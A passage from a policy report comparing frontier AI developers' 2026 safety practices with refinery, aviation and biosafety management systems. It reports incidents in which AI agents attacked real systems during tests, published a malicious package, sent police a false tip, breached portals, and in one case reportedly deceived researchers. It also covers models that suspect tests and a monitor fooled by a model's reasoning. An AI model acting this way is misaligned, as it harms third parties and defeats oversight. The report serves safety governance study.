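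The U.S. Government policy narrows this gap. An institution that takes any federal life-science money must now assess all of its life-science research and report privately funded work of concern once a year. That would have brought the Boston study to the government's attention, though the funding ban would not have stopped it. A company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same and warned that refusing may affect its chances of future funding. Purely computational research is mostly outside the ban, even when researchers design new forms of an agent, unless someone proposes to make them.

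The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the 2025 order directed officials to develop a strategy for research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered. According to the 2026 policy, only new legislation could stop such research nationwide. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in the rules on buying synthetic DNA and argues that Congress could close the DNA gap with existing text.

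## Which parts of frontier AI development are routine, and which are not?

A frontier AI developer, like a virus laboratory, does both routine work and experiments that may have unexpected results. The stages of its work are data and security, training, capability tests, internal use, release and monitoring, and several of them include both kinds.

### From raw data to a working model

Developers collect and filter large amounts of text, images and code, and control access to them. They also have to protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. Deciding who may open a file, which machines may send data out and when an employee's access ends is everyday work with familiar hazards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a push of this kind in spring 2026. The company, which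 makes the Claude models, cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet exit criteria before returning to its earlier work.

Training is harder to classify. A model first learns patterns from data. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Small runs are frequent, and developers lose little by abandoning one. The largest run is an experiment at full size, as the first Shuttle flight was. Unlike NASA, though, developers can save copies of the model along the way and return to one. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer"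 on tasks that had never mentioned one.

Even the largest run depends on repetitive production work. Reinforcement learning needs many environments, each a task with a scoring rule, and a badly made environment rewards cheating. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing them faster than it could vet them. Some runs had also accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April the company froze all changes to its environments for about a month, set a specification that each one had to meet, and required every repaired environment to pass certification again before reuse. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for cheating, broken tasks and other faults.

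Anthropic had come late to management of change, but an experiment suggests that the effort was worthwhile. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating, and in simulations that model tried to break out of its test computer and attack other systems. The company's released models did much less of this in the same simulations. Flawed tasks can therefore seriously damage a model, although Anthropic only suspects that they contributed to its real incidents. Some staff also dismissed the review's automated warnings as false positives, much as NASA came to discount the Shuttle's foam strikes, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

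Capability tests are only partly routine, because staff follow a written procedure that they may run thousands of times, but the model under test is new. Internal use is less predictable, because employees use models as agents, programs that choose their own steps, such as writing and running code. Nobody writes those steps down beforehand, so the developer can only limit which files, machines and websites an agent may access.

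Before a release, staff can use a checklist to confirm that the filters are on and the access settings are right. Deciding whether the model is safe enough is not routine, because few earlier releases resemble it. Monitoring after release is routine in much the same way as an airline's flight-data programme, with automatic filters checking a vast number of similar conversations for known kinds of misuse.

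| Stage | Described work | Known hazards | Stable baseline | Frequent feedback | Recoverable failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and security | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes, unless weights leak |
| Making training tasks | Yes | Mostly | Yes, with a written specification | Yes | Yes, by returning to a saved copy |
| Largest training runs | Inputs only | Partly | No | No | Usually, until someone uses or copies the model |
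| Capability tests | The procedure, but not the model's behaviour | Partly | The procedure only | Yes | Yes, if nothing gets out |
| Internal use | Limits, but not each step | Partly | No | Yes | Depends on what agents can reach |
| Release | Final checks only | Partly | No | No | Yes for a hosted service, no for published weights |
| Monitoring | Yes | Listed kinds of misuse only | Mostly | Yes | Only if alarms come early |

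Protecting model weights is an odd case because the work is routine but the worst failure is permanent. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall weights once they have been copied.

### Late discoveries in 2026

If the table is right, ordinary safety steps should have prevented or shortened many of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026. In these incidents, agents acted on outside computers without authorization, or people got past the developer's own controls. Most went unnoticed, or unreported to the people affected, for weeks or months. OpenAI was responsible for two of the incidents in the table.

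| What happened | When | Who found out, and when | Ordinary steps most likely to have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems during a test | January | Anthropic, in August | Checking the test network before the start; reading the logs |
| First of three similar attacks by other Claude models | April | Anthropic, in late July | The same |
| Contractors misused an access key to Claude models | Spring | Anthropic, in April, after several weeks | Routine checks of who is using which keys |
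| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal | June | The government, in September | Limits on where agents can go; a deadline for telling victims |
| An OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face | July | OpenAI, about a week late | Live alarms on agents' network traffic |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false murder tip | 18 July | Philadelphia police, on 7 October | A what-if review of the task; checks on outgoing forms |

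Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports the false tip. Other cases included running commands on a server through a basic software flaw and working around restrictions on data that required a fee or a token. Some involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, it wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, though the page contained no description.

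Nobody could have fully described this work in advance, because the pages were random. But someone could have asked what would happen if a page had a form whose submissions a real person would read. The what-if method in the chemical industry's handbook is meant for such questions. Blocking all form submissions in the browser would have been a stronger control than another instruction, and would have worked even on pages nobody had anticipated.

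Detection was the other weak step. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the site had marked the tip as spam and that police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October, 81 days after it was submitted. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had run. It has since introduced a hold point by turning off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

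### The attacks during hacking tests

The four attacks by Claude models did more harm. Anthropic reported in September that in each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but the contractor that built the tests had mistakenly left a connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

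Refineries review their equipment before start-up and have a duty to manage their contractors. Similar steps would probably have prevented all four attacks, because anyone who tried to load an outside website from the test computer would have found the open connection. Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its testing partners to check that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, to have the model try to escape under close supervision, and to confirm that each exercise has a solution, since models often go out of bounds when there isn't one.

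Anthropic already had the transcripts that would have revealed the attacks. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, it began reviewing them on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. An internal audit should have prompted that review, rather than a competitor's report. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a batch that contained the January attack. A later search covered 481 million. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them without finding any other case as severe.

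That number sounds like the plentiful feedback an airline gets from its flights. Most of those transcripts are weak evidence, though, because a model with no route to the internet could not have attacked anyone on it. A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, provides a better estimate of what Mythos 5 did when it had one. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. That is 21%, and with so few runs the 95% interval goes from about 11% to 35%. (The runs came from one exercise, so the rate for other tasks could be quite different.)

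A check before the start would not have helped the institute, because the connection was open on purpose. Only a reviewer who asked what this particular model might do with the connection could have seen the hazard, and Anthropic's testing before release had shown no sign of it.

Anthropic's view of its own incidents changed in the same direction. In July it described them as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that their targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. This correction took less than six weeks, which is quick compared with the roughly 20 months NASA took to call Starliner's flight a serious mishap. The open connection was only part of the explanation, and closing it would have protected the victims but left the company unaware of how its model behaved.

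### Reporting and access control

*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The ordinary step that would have shortened that delay is better monitoring if OpenAI found out only in September, or faster reporting if it knew earlier. Other cases at the company suggest problems with both. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the Hugging Face intrusion, that OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI. In a separate case, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) wrote that unnamed employees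 had known about it for weeks, but the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Staff at CDC's influenza laboratory had also known of a contamination for weeks before the agency's leaders did. A 24-hour deadline like the one in the new US pathogen policy would remove most of the discretion that allows such delays.

Some failures had nothing to do with a model's behaviour. The most basic kind is a safety filter that is off, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A developer can test a filter as routinely as a refinery tests its relief valves, by regularly sending it a request that it ought to block. The same article reports that a few people at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain the contractors' access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two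 weeks. Nobody took any model weights. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Its emergency response worked well, but its routine checks had missed the problem for several weeks.

### Abilities that arrive ahead of forecast

Routine safety planning is less reliable when a new model's capabilities are unknown. Developers forecast those capabilities, mostly by extending the trend from earlier models, and plan safeguards and security around the forecast. Claude Mythos Preview departed from the trend. Evaluators often measure a model by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated a horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview, against about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. The exact figure is doubtful because it is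 a forecaster's inference, but a sevenfold jump would still make a hazard analysis from two months earlier a poor guide.

Anthropic's security work that spring shows how such a jump affects routine work. The company concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because well-resourced attackers would want to steal a model this capable. Staff already knew how to restrict accounts and block traffic, but they could not have used the previous year's plan to decide how much protection was needed.

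A model's behaviour can surprise its developer as much as its abilities can. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its rules before one arose by accident. In a test of this kind that it built afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic now includes the test in its checks before release. Refineries learn from accidents in the same way, but this approach leaves situations that no one has listed yet untested.

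### Models that suspect a test

A relief valve opens at the same pressure whether or not a technician is testing it, but developers can no longer assume that their models behave the same way in tests as in use. Anthropic withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results from scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail and worse. According to a passage of the model's *System Card* (2025) reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, the model often stated in all three families of scenario that it might be in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real situation. More recently, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases.

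Suppose that a model behaved well whenever it said it might be in a test, and misbehaved 10% of the time when it did not. If it said so in 96% of test runs, the test would record misbehaviour in only 0.4% of cases (4% × 10%), although the rate in real use might be close to 10%. Running the test more often would measure the 0.4% more precisely but would not give a better estimate of the real rate. Ordinary monitoring relies on repetition, so this problem is more basic than a shortage of data. The example is extreme, since a model that mentions a test may behave just as it would have anyway.

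A test can also overestimate harmful behavior. In the replicated hacking exercise, the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better with real victims, in which case 30% is too high. But Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation while attacking it. In later experiments, it stopped only when Anthropic provided unambiguous evidence that the internet was real.

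The same problem weakens monitoring. Anthropic tested a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards for signs of sabotage or recklessness, on transcripts of its earlier incidents. It missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model had written that everything was simulated, and this led the monitor to the same conclusion. Monitors that watched for attempts to leave the test environment, and blocked them live, caught the behaviour reliably. Limiting what a model can reach depends much less on interpreting its reasoning, which is a good reason to base routine controls on such limits.

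### Reviews that take longer than the progress they cover

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 measuring how fast the company's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration on messier work is less certain.

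METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

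A refinery can go up to three years between audits and five between reviews of its hazard analysis. At double the old pace, three years would bring as much AI progress as six used to, and five as much as ten. Anthropic publishes risk reports far more often, every three to six months, but each interval now brings about six to twelve months of progress at the earlier rate. METR's own eleven weeks would bring about five months.

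Releases have also come closer together. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. Some of these models may be closely related enough for a review of one to apply to another, as with a refinery's representative batch, but someone has to establish that for each model.

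Outside review has already fallen behind AI development. In May, METR (2026) criticized part of Anthropic's February risk report, objecting that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research and relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence. By then Anthropic already had Mythos Preview. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, appeared on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A warning that arrives 16 weeks late is of limited use to people deciding what to train next. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the measurements are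 also getting more difficult.

Fast development disrupts safety steps triggered by events less than it disrupts scheduled ones. A refinery must begin investigating a serious near miss within 48 hours, and a check of the test network before each evaluation happens as often as the evaluations do. Automation also helps, since no human team could have read 9.2 million transcripts. Reviews that need human judgement are the bottleneck, and a developer whose reviewers fall behind can either let unreviewed work through or stop producing it. Anthropic let unreviewed training environments through until April 2026, then stopped producing environments for about a month.

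## What have AI laws and company frameworks borrowed from safety management systems?

By December 2025, twelve AI developers had published a frontier safety framework, a policy that links dangerous model capabilities to the safeguards they require. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the European Union and California have since written rules around these frameworks. For most developers, they are the closest equivalent to a refinery's process file and hazard analysis. But a refinery begins with a description of the work, while developers using these frameworks begin with what the finished model might enable somebody to do.

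### One model's path through one framework

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. For each, staff write a threat model, an account of how the capability could lead to severe harm, and set two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" would significantly increase an existing risk, and OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced that risk. A model that reaches "Critical" would create a new kind of threat, and safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI never means to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, approves the threat models and recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

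Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI had tested a model called Astra and could not rule out that it had reached the upper threshold, "critical" ability in cyberattacks. The company expanded its testing, slowed Astra's development, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, making it the first model the company had rated that high. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

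OpenAI released the model later that month as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* lists the protections the company had added, including stronger barriers against harmful hacking, stricter isolation of the model during development, and encryption of its saved copies.

The sequence ran as the framework intended, from capability to test to safeguards to decision. But a threshold only helps if somebody suspects that a model is near it, and a different model exposed this weakness. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated the model's capabilities.

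OpenAI then made close monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Automatic classifiers check every token, or fragment of text, that the model processes, and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold.

### What twelve companies have in common

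METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies and finds nine recurring elements. All twelve had rules on safeguards at release, accountability and updating the policy, and eleven had rules on protecting model weights. Nine companies set capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

The commitments that could most disrupt a developer's business were less common. Nine companies stated conditions for halting a release, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no such condition for development. Only seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, which matters because weak testing can make a dangerous model appear to be below the threshold. These counts cover written commitments, which may differ from what companies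 did, and they predate OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework.

Some of the thresholds measure models against a fixed baseline, an idea that could have helped NASA. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help in making a biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares against a world without generative AI. NASA's reviewers accepted worse and worse damage partly because they compared each flight with the flights before it. A developer that compared each model only with its predecessor could make the same mistake, since every step might look small.

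The terms "meaningful" assistance and "significantly" increased risk are still loose, and leave as much to judgement as "non-trivial likelihood" does in the new US pathogen policy.

### What the European Union and California require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

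That chapter requires each signatory to assign responsibility for severe risks at every level, from the board to the teams doing the work, and to give those people enough money and staff. The signatory must also have someone check internally that the process works, protect employees who raise concerns, and reassess its framework at least once a year. After a serious incident, it must send the EU's AI Office a first report within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm.

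A signatory must finish its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the European market. During development, it must also run lighter tests at points it has set in advance, for example based on time or on the amount of computing power used in training.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, protection of unreleased weights, internal governance, use of outside assessors and response to incidents. They must review the framework every year and publicly explain any material change within 30 days. They must also give staff an anonymous way to report dangers. California's attorney general can seek up to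 $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 also covers internal use. The developer must review its risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, and by default it sends the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. This is sensible because many of the 2026 incidents involved models still in testing or internal use.

The incident rules would have missed some of those cases. In California a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition mostly requires that somebody was hurt, or that a model deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. Claude Mythos 5 probably did neither when it got into a security company's database. The EU's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches fits better, but it begins only when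 the developer learns of the incident. Anthropic did not discover its model's January attack until August, and a reporting deadline would not have made it look sooner.

Both sets of rules had passed their main starting dates by late 2026. The AI Act gave the Commission power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November, Anthropic's chief executive was still outlining possible legislation for the United States as a whole. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and wider measures to pace development. The first two are familiar from refinery safety management, but refineries have no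 counterpart to a limit on how fast the whole industry may improve its product.

### Measured against a full system

| Part of a safety management system | Company frameworks | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible people | All twelve cover accountability, in varying detail | Roles from the board to working teams | Developer describes its own governance |
| Hazard identification | Usually a short list of capabilities | Four listed risks, plus a process for finding others | Catastrophic risks only |
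| Limit on acceptable risk | Capability thresholds in nine of twelve | Measurable tiers | Thresholds that the developer chooses |
| Management of change | New or much stronger models, not everyday procedures | Tests at set points; updated reports on changed models | New or substantially modified models |
| Incident handling | Not one of the nine common elements | Reports within 2 to 15 days | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
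| Audit | Varies | Internal checks, and outside evaluators in most cases | Developer describes any outside assessment |
| Training and control of everyday jobs | Not one of the nine common elements | Little detail | Little detail |

Developers have adopted the parts of a safety management system that deal with large decisions, such as who is responsible and what counts as too dangerous, so the top half of the table is fairly full. The empty or vague cells are mostly at the activity level, such as setting up a test network or issuing an access key. None of the nine common elements covers supervising contractors or checking equipment before starting, although some companies' policies or internal rules may. This gap had consequences, because contractors misconfigured the tests in which Claude models attacked real systems. In 2006, the national laboratories' institutional rules were also stronger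 than their planning of individual experiments.

Taken together, recent measures from OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to an ordinary safety management system than the earlier frameworks were. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, arranges the company's controls by stage. Staff contain models in sealed test environments during research, test and monitor them during internal use, and guard against misuse after release. A separate part covers responding to incidents and disclosing them. Anthropic introduced access limits and pre-test checks this year.

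Under a frontier safety framework, a test result can also force a review even when everyone followed the approved procedure. The refinery rule mostly lacks this trigger, because management of change starts with a proposed change. Biosafety's new duty to stop after a dangerous surprise works much like the frameworks. Changes to the inputs still matter, because several developers use the growth in computing power to decide when to test, but the test result then determines which safeguards they need.

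A trigger based on capability tests helps when the size of a training run is a poor guide to what the model can do. But it depends on the test and covers only the capabilities that somebody listed. It also needs a level above the current one, so the EU Code asks for at least one measurable risk tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's framework has nothing above Critical, so when Astra reached that level in cybersecurity, the company had no higher tier for the next model. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the document because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

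### Does established risk management transfer?

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, found that AI companies' early safety policies made surprisingly little use of what other industries already know about managing risk. Their main complaint was that no developer had stated a risk tolerance, meaning a level of risk it promises not to exceed. The FAA's tolerance for aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Without such a figure, developers set their tolerance implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and outsiders cannot tell what it is.

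The paper's method links the tolerance, a risk indicator (such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks), and a control indicator (such as how often users get past the model's safeguards or how hard it would be to steal the weights). Fixing any two determines the third. In the paper's invented example, a model that scores 60% on a hacking benchmark needs a certain level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

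Suppose experts judge that a model with no safeguards would create a 20% yearly chance of some disaster, and the tolerance is 1%. Assuming safeguards cut the risk in proportion, they have to remove 95% of it, because 0.20 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.01. If the next model's risk without safeguards is 50%, they have to remove 98%. If no available safeguard is that good, development must stop until one exists.

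The calculation depends on the accuracy of the first estimate. If the experts said 20% and the truth was 50%, safeguards that remove 95% of the risk would leave 2.5% instead of the tolerated 1%. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking test scores to real harm remains difficult, and they suggest structured surveys of experts until better methods exist. Aviation can use its accident record to tell whether its figure is realistic, but no such record exists for checking the experts' answers.

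The organizational advice is easier to accept. Campos and colleagues want a senior manager to own each major risk, and a separate chief risk officer who can challenge those managers without making the decisions. They also want a board committee to oversee both and an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. This is very close to what the Columbia board recommended for NASA, and it doesn't require anyone to quantify the risk.

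Campos and colleagues also argue that a developer should do most of this work before the final training run begins, because some safeguards, especially security, take a long time to build, and because there is less commercial pressure before a finished model is waiting for release. Developers can set the tolerance, write the scenarios and choose the thresholds early, then use the trend from earlier models to predict which thresholds the new one will cross. Only the measuring and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) that is not limited to known dangers are left for later.

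In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each underestimated a model's abilities and had to catch up on security or monitoring afterwards. This supports the advice to prepare early but undermines forecasts of model abilities. Earlier preparation would have helped both companies only if they had prepared for a model considerably stronger than the one they expected.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) are less confident that there is a settled body of practice to transfer. Their review, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, lists unresolved problems at each stage of risk management. They write that existing AI standards mostly address systems that do one job, and that some of the safety practices frontier developers have adopted don't match established standards or may even undermine them. They also write that the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form.

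Product safety standards, for example, start with the product's intended use. A manufacturer of infusion pumps can state that in a sentence, but a developer of a general-purpose model has customers who use it to write poetry, code and legal letters, and others who will find uses that nobody foresaw. The description that a safety management system needs first is therefore hard to write, even before anyone considers how dangerous the model is.

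Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems into three kinds: those where scientists lack agreement, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees what to do but developers don't do it. More research might settle how to estimate the chance that a model helps an attacker, but developers can check a test network before use without any research.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, who both worked on the earlier paper, also contributed to the Oxford one, which cites the earlier framework as one proposal among several. To keep its scope manageable, the Oxford paper leaves out monitoring, record-keeping, reporting and communication, which take up most of an airline's safety effort. Its doubts therefore apply mainly to how developers measure and accept risk. These doubts are serious, but they are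 no reason to postpone audits, incident reporting or independent challenge, which other industries used long before they could estimate their risks well.

OpenAI takes a position somewhere between the two. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It would like this documentation to become a full safety case, but doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

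### Have the frameworks changed any decisions?

The clearest example is Astra in August, when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level and publicly slowed development, as its own rules required. The slowdown had a modest effect, since the model still came out in September.

The next case has less to do with the thresholds. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed on 28 September that it would not release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

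Deception is not among the three dangers in OpenAI's framework, so a capability threshold probably did not stop the release of GPT-6.1. The company seems to have applied a separate standard for how a model behaves. It is encouraging that managers stopped a finished product because of test results, which NASA's managers seldom did, but the case also suggests that capability thresholds are too narrow. The EU Code allows developers to define their risk tiers by a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and the GPT-6.1 case is a good argument for doing so. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

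Anthropic's delay came earlier in a model's development, before pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement of 30 November. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision.

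This is roughly what Campos and colleagues recommended, since security work is much more useful before a model exists than after someone has stolen it. But Anthropic's leaders decided on the delay after raising their own standard, and Amodei did not describe it as the result of a model crossing a threshold. Because they raised the standard voluntarily, they can lower it again.

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait addresses internal use, which release checks miss. It works as a hold point if a named person must review stated evidence before day 14 and can extend the wait. If work simply resumes after 14 days, the company still has two weeks to notice problems, which is useful but weaker.

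Critics thought the measures were too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction, but Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. The group's forecasters estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is presumably small because smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues and its competitors have not stopped. This estimate is a fair measure of how much the delay slows the field, but the delay's stated purpose was to better protect Anthropic's next model, which the estimate measures poorly.

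METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report concerns a decision that may have come too late. In the report, Anthropic assessed whether AI was speeding up its own research enough to matter under its safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with what METR learned from the private one. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

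The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, including METR's own. A refinery allows for uncertainty by setting its alarm well below the pressure at which the vessel would fail. A developer can do the same by treating a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule out that it has been, as OpenAI did with Astra. In August, Anthropic faced a similar doubt and said publicly that it was still below the threshold.

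In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR raised a related objection to the February report, that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate research. METR wrote one review of the report as it stood in April and another that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make, so outside criticism was evidently affecting the text.

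On 10 November, five days after METR published its review of the August report, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The timing suggests the review influenced the disclosure, though a company about to sell shares has other reasons to disclose a risk.

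## What would have to change for the approach to fit research?

OpenAI slowed Astra because its staff suspected the model was near a threshold, and Anthropic delayed pretraining because its leaders had raised their own standard. A research organization also needs a way to stop dangerous work when nobody suspects a problem and managers want to continue. Refineries, national laboratories and biosafety committees already use most of the parts this requires, and test pilots use the most important one.

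### An adapted system

Repeated work could stay under an ordinary safety management system. At an AI developer, repeated work includes granting access to model weights, vetting training tasks, checking that a test network is closed, and monitoring users' conversations.

Research would run under permits limited in scope and duration. A permit for a large training run would state how much computing power the run may use, which networks the model can reach, who may use the model, when staff will test it, and what scores they expect. It would expire when the run ended. Researchers at the national laboratories stopped consulting their broad permits because each one covered so many experiments, so a permit for dangerous work should cover only one experiment.

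Every planned test would be a hold point, where the run pauses until an independent authority has reviewed the results. This authority, like the one the Columbia board proposed for NASA, would have no release date to meet and could stop the run.

| Work | Main control | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Access, training tasks, test networks, monitoring | Written procedures, checks before starting, audits | Anyone doing the job |
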